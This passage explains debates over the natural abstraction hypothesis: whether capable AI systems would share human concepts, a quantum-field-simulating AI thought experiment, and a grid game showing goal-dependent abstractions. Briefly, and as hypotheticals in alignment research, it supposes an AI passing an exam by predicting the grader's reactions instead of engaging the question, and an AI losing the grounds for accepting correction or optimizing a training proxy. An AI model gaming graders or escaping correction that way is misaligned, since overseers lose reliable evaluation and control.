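On this view, the concepts of physics could all be refined and people would still be unable to state the goals they care most about. One commenter replied that anyone predicting human behaviour has to account for how humans work, and that treating people as pursuing certain goals is an efficient way to do so. Systems that predict people well would then represent human values as a fact about people, though the commenter did not think this would make the systems share those values.

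The short essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that a more capable system may have no better way to pick out dogs or chairs than the features people use, but is likely to invent new mathematics and physics. It adds that an engineer might train a system to accept correction from people, only for the system to stop believing that people exist. The history of physics counts against this worry, since physicists still believed in temperature after they learned about molecules. But the worry would be justified if a system concluded that people do not exist, as chemists concluded about phlogiston.

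Yudkowsky thought that he and Wentworth probably disagreed more about whether machine learning can reliably direct a system towards any intended goal, even if a good translation exists during training. Wentworth doubted that this was the larger disagreement, because he did not expect such training to work either. He had hoped that people would find other ways to set a system's goal.

### A system that models people as quantum fields

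Wentworth illustrated how an AI could be very capable without using human concepts by imagining one that simulates the whole world as quantum fields. The simulation includes people's brains, and therefore their concepts, but the AI never uses those concepts in its own calculations. To give the AI a goal stated in human terms, someone would need to specify that goal at the level of quantum fields.

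Another commenter objected that the AI would have to understand human concepts to hold a conversation or pass a physics exam. Wentworth, who said he was playing devil's advocate, answered that it could simulate what would happen after each sound it might make and choose the sound with the best result. In an exam, it could predict how the grader would react to each answer without considering what the question meant. But the AI's own goal would then determine which result was best. If someone asked it to improve a company in ways they would accept after long thought, its concepts of the company and of acceptance might be quite different from theirs.

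The commenter replied that the AI could accurately predict whether a person would call something part of the company. A third participant accepted this as long as there was a real person whose answers the AI could predict, but said that with nobody to ask, the AI would have to rely on whatever quantity had matched the person's answers during training. That quantity might be the movement of air in the room where the person spoke, or the contents of a particular computer's memory, and it would soon have nothing to do with the person's opinions. A further reply was that someone could always be present, that the AI would have had plenty of practice at working out a person's views from its simulation, and that failing in unfamiliar conditions is a general problem in machine learning, not one specific to alien concepts.

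Every human concept remains recoverable from the simulation in this example, so the AI has not replaced them. It also gets their predictive benefit, since it can forecast exactly what people will say about them. But it has no reason to act on them, just as a historian who knows which days the almanac called unlucky can still travel on those days. No one expects a real system to calculate at this level. Wentworth said his median expectation was closer to his critic's, and a system with limited computing power would need shorter descriptions of people. The thought experiment shows that high capability does not logically require human concepts, but it does not show how likely real systems are to do without them.

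### Whether abstractions depend on the observer

People might also share abstractions because they are similar to one another, not because the world has one best set. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when systems use the same abstractions, it is almost entirely because the systems are similar. A system with a black-and-white camera would have no concept of blue, however long it watched the same scene as a system with a colour camera. A system with enough memory could store the right action for every situation and need no categories.

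In the essay's strongest example, two systems with different goals play a game on a six-by-six grid of black and white squares. They see the same grid and have the same limits on the length of their programs. One scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. The other scores points for black squares in the central four-by-four block and white squares around the edge. The first system would probably divide the grid into top and bottom, and the second into centre and edge. Eight of the 18 squares in each half belong to the centre, so knowing which half a square is in doesn't help predict whether it is in the centre.

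Neither division refines the other. Each system represents only the division it needs, but it also tracks the exact position of the square it is on, and the other division can be computed from that position. Goals can thus determine which concepts an observer represents without making other concepts unrecoverable.

A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis replied under the essay that systems with different senses, limits and goals should still converge on the same abstractions if they become capable enough across a wide range of tasks. People cannot see infrared or radio waves, yet they came to use both concepts as their abilities grew. Less capable systems would each use only some of the natural abstractions. A highly capable system could avoid them, but might need exponentially more computing power or data. Another commenter said that if both systems played on the same grid, each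 would have to learn how the other divided the grid in order to predict its moves.

This reply assumes that observers refine their concepts as they become more capable, adding the ones they lack rather than replacing one set with another. The Chicago landscapers, who kept a second way of grouping trees, fit this assumption fairly well. The reply also makes the hypothesis hard to test, since its defenders can explain any difference between two systems by saying that one is not yet capable enough. They could make it easier to test by saying in advance how capable two systems must be, and across how many tasks, before a lasting difference in their concepts would count against the hypothesis.
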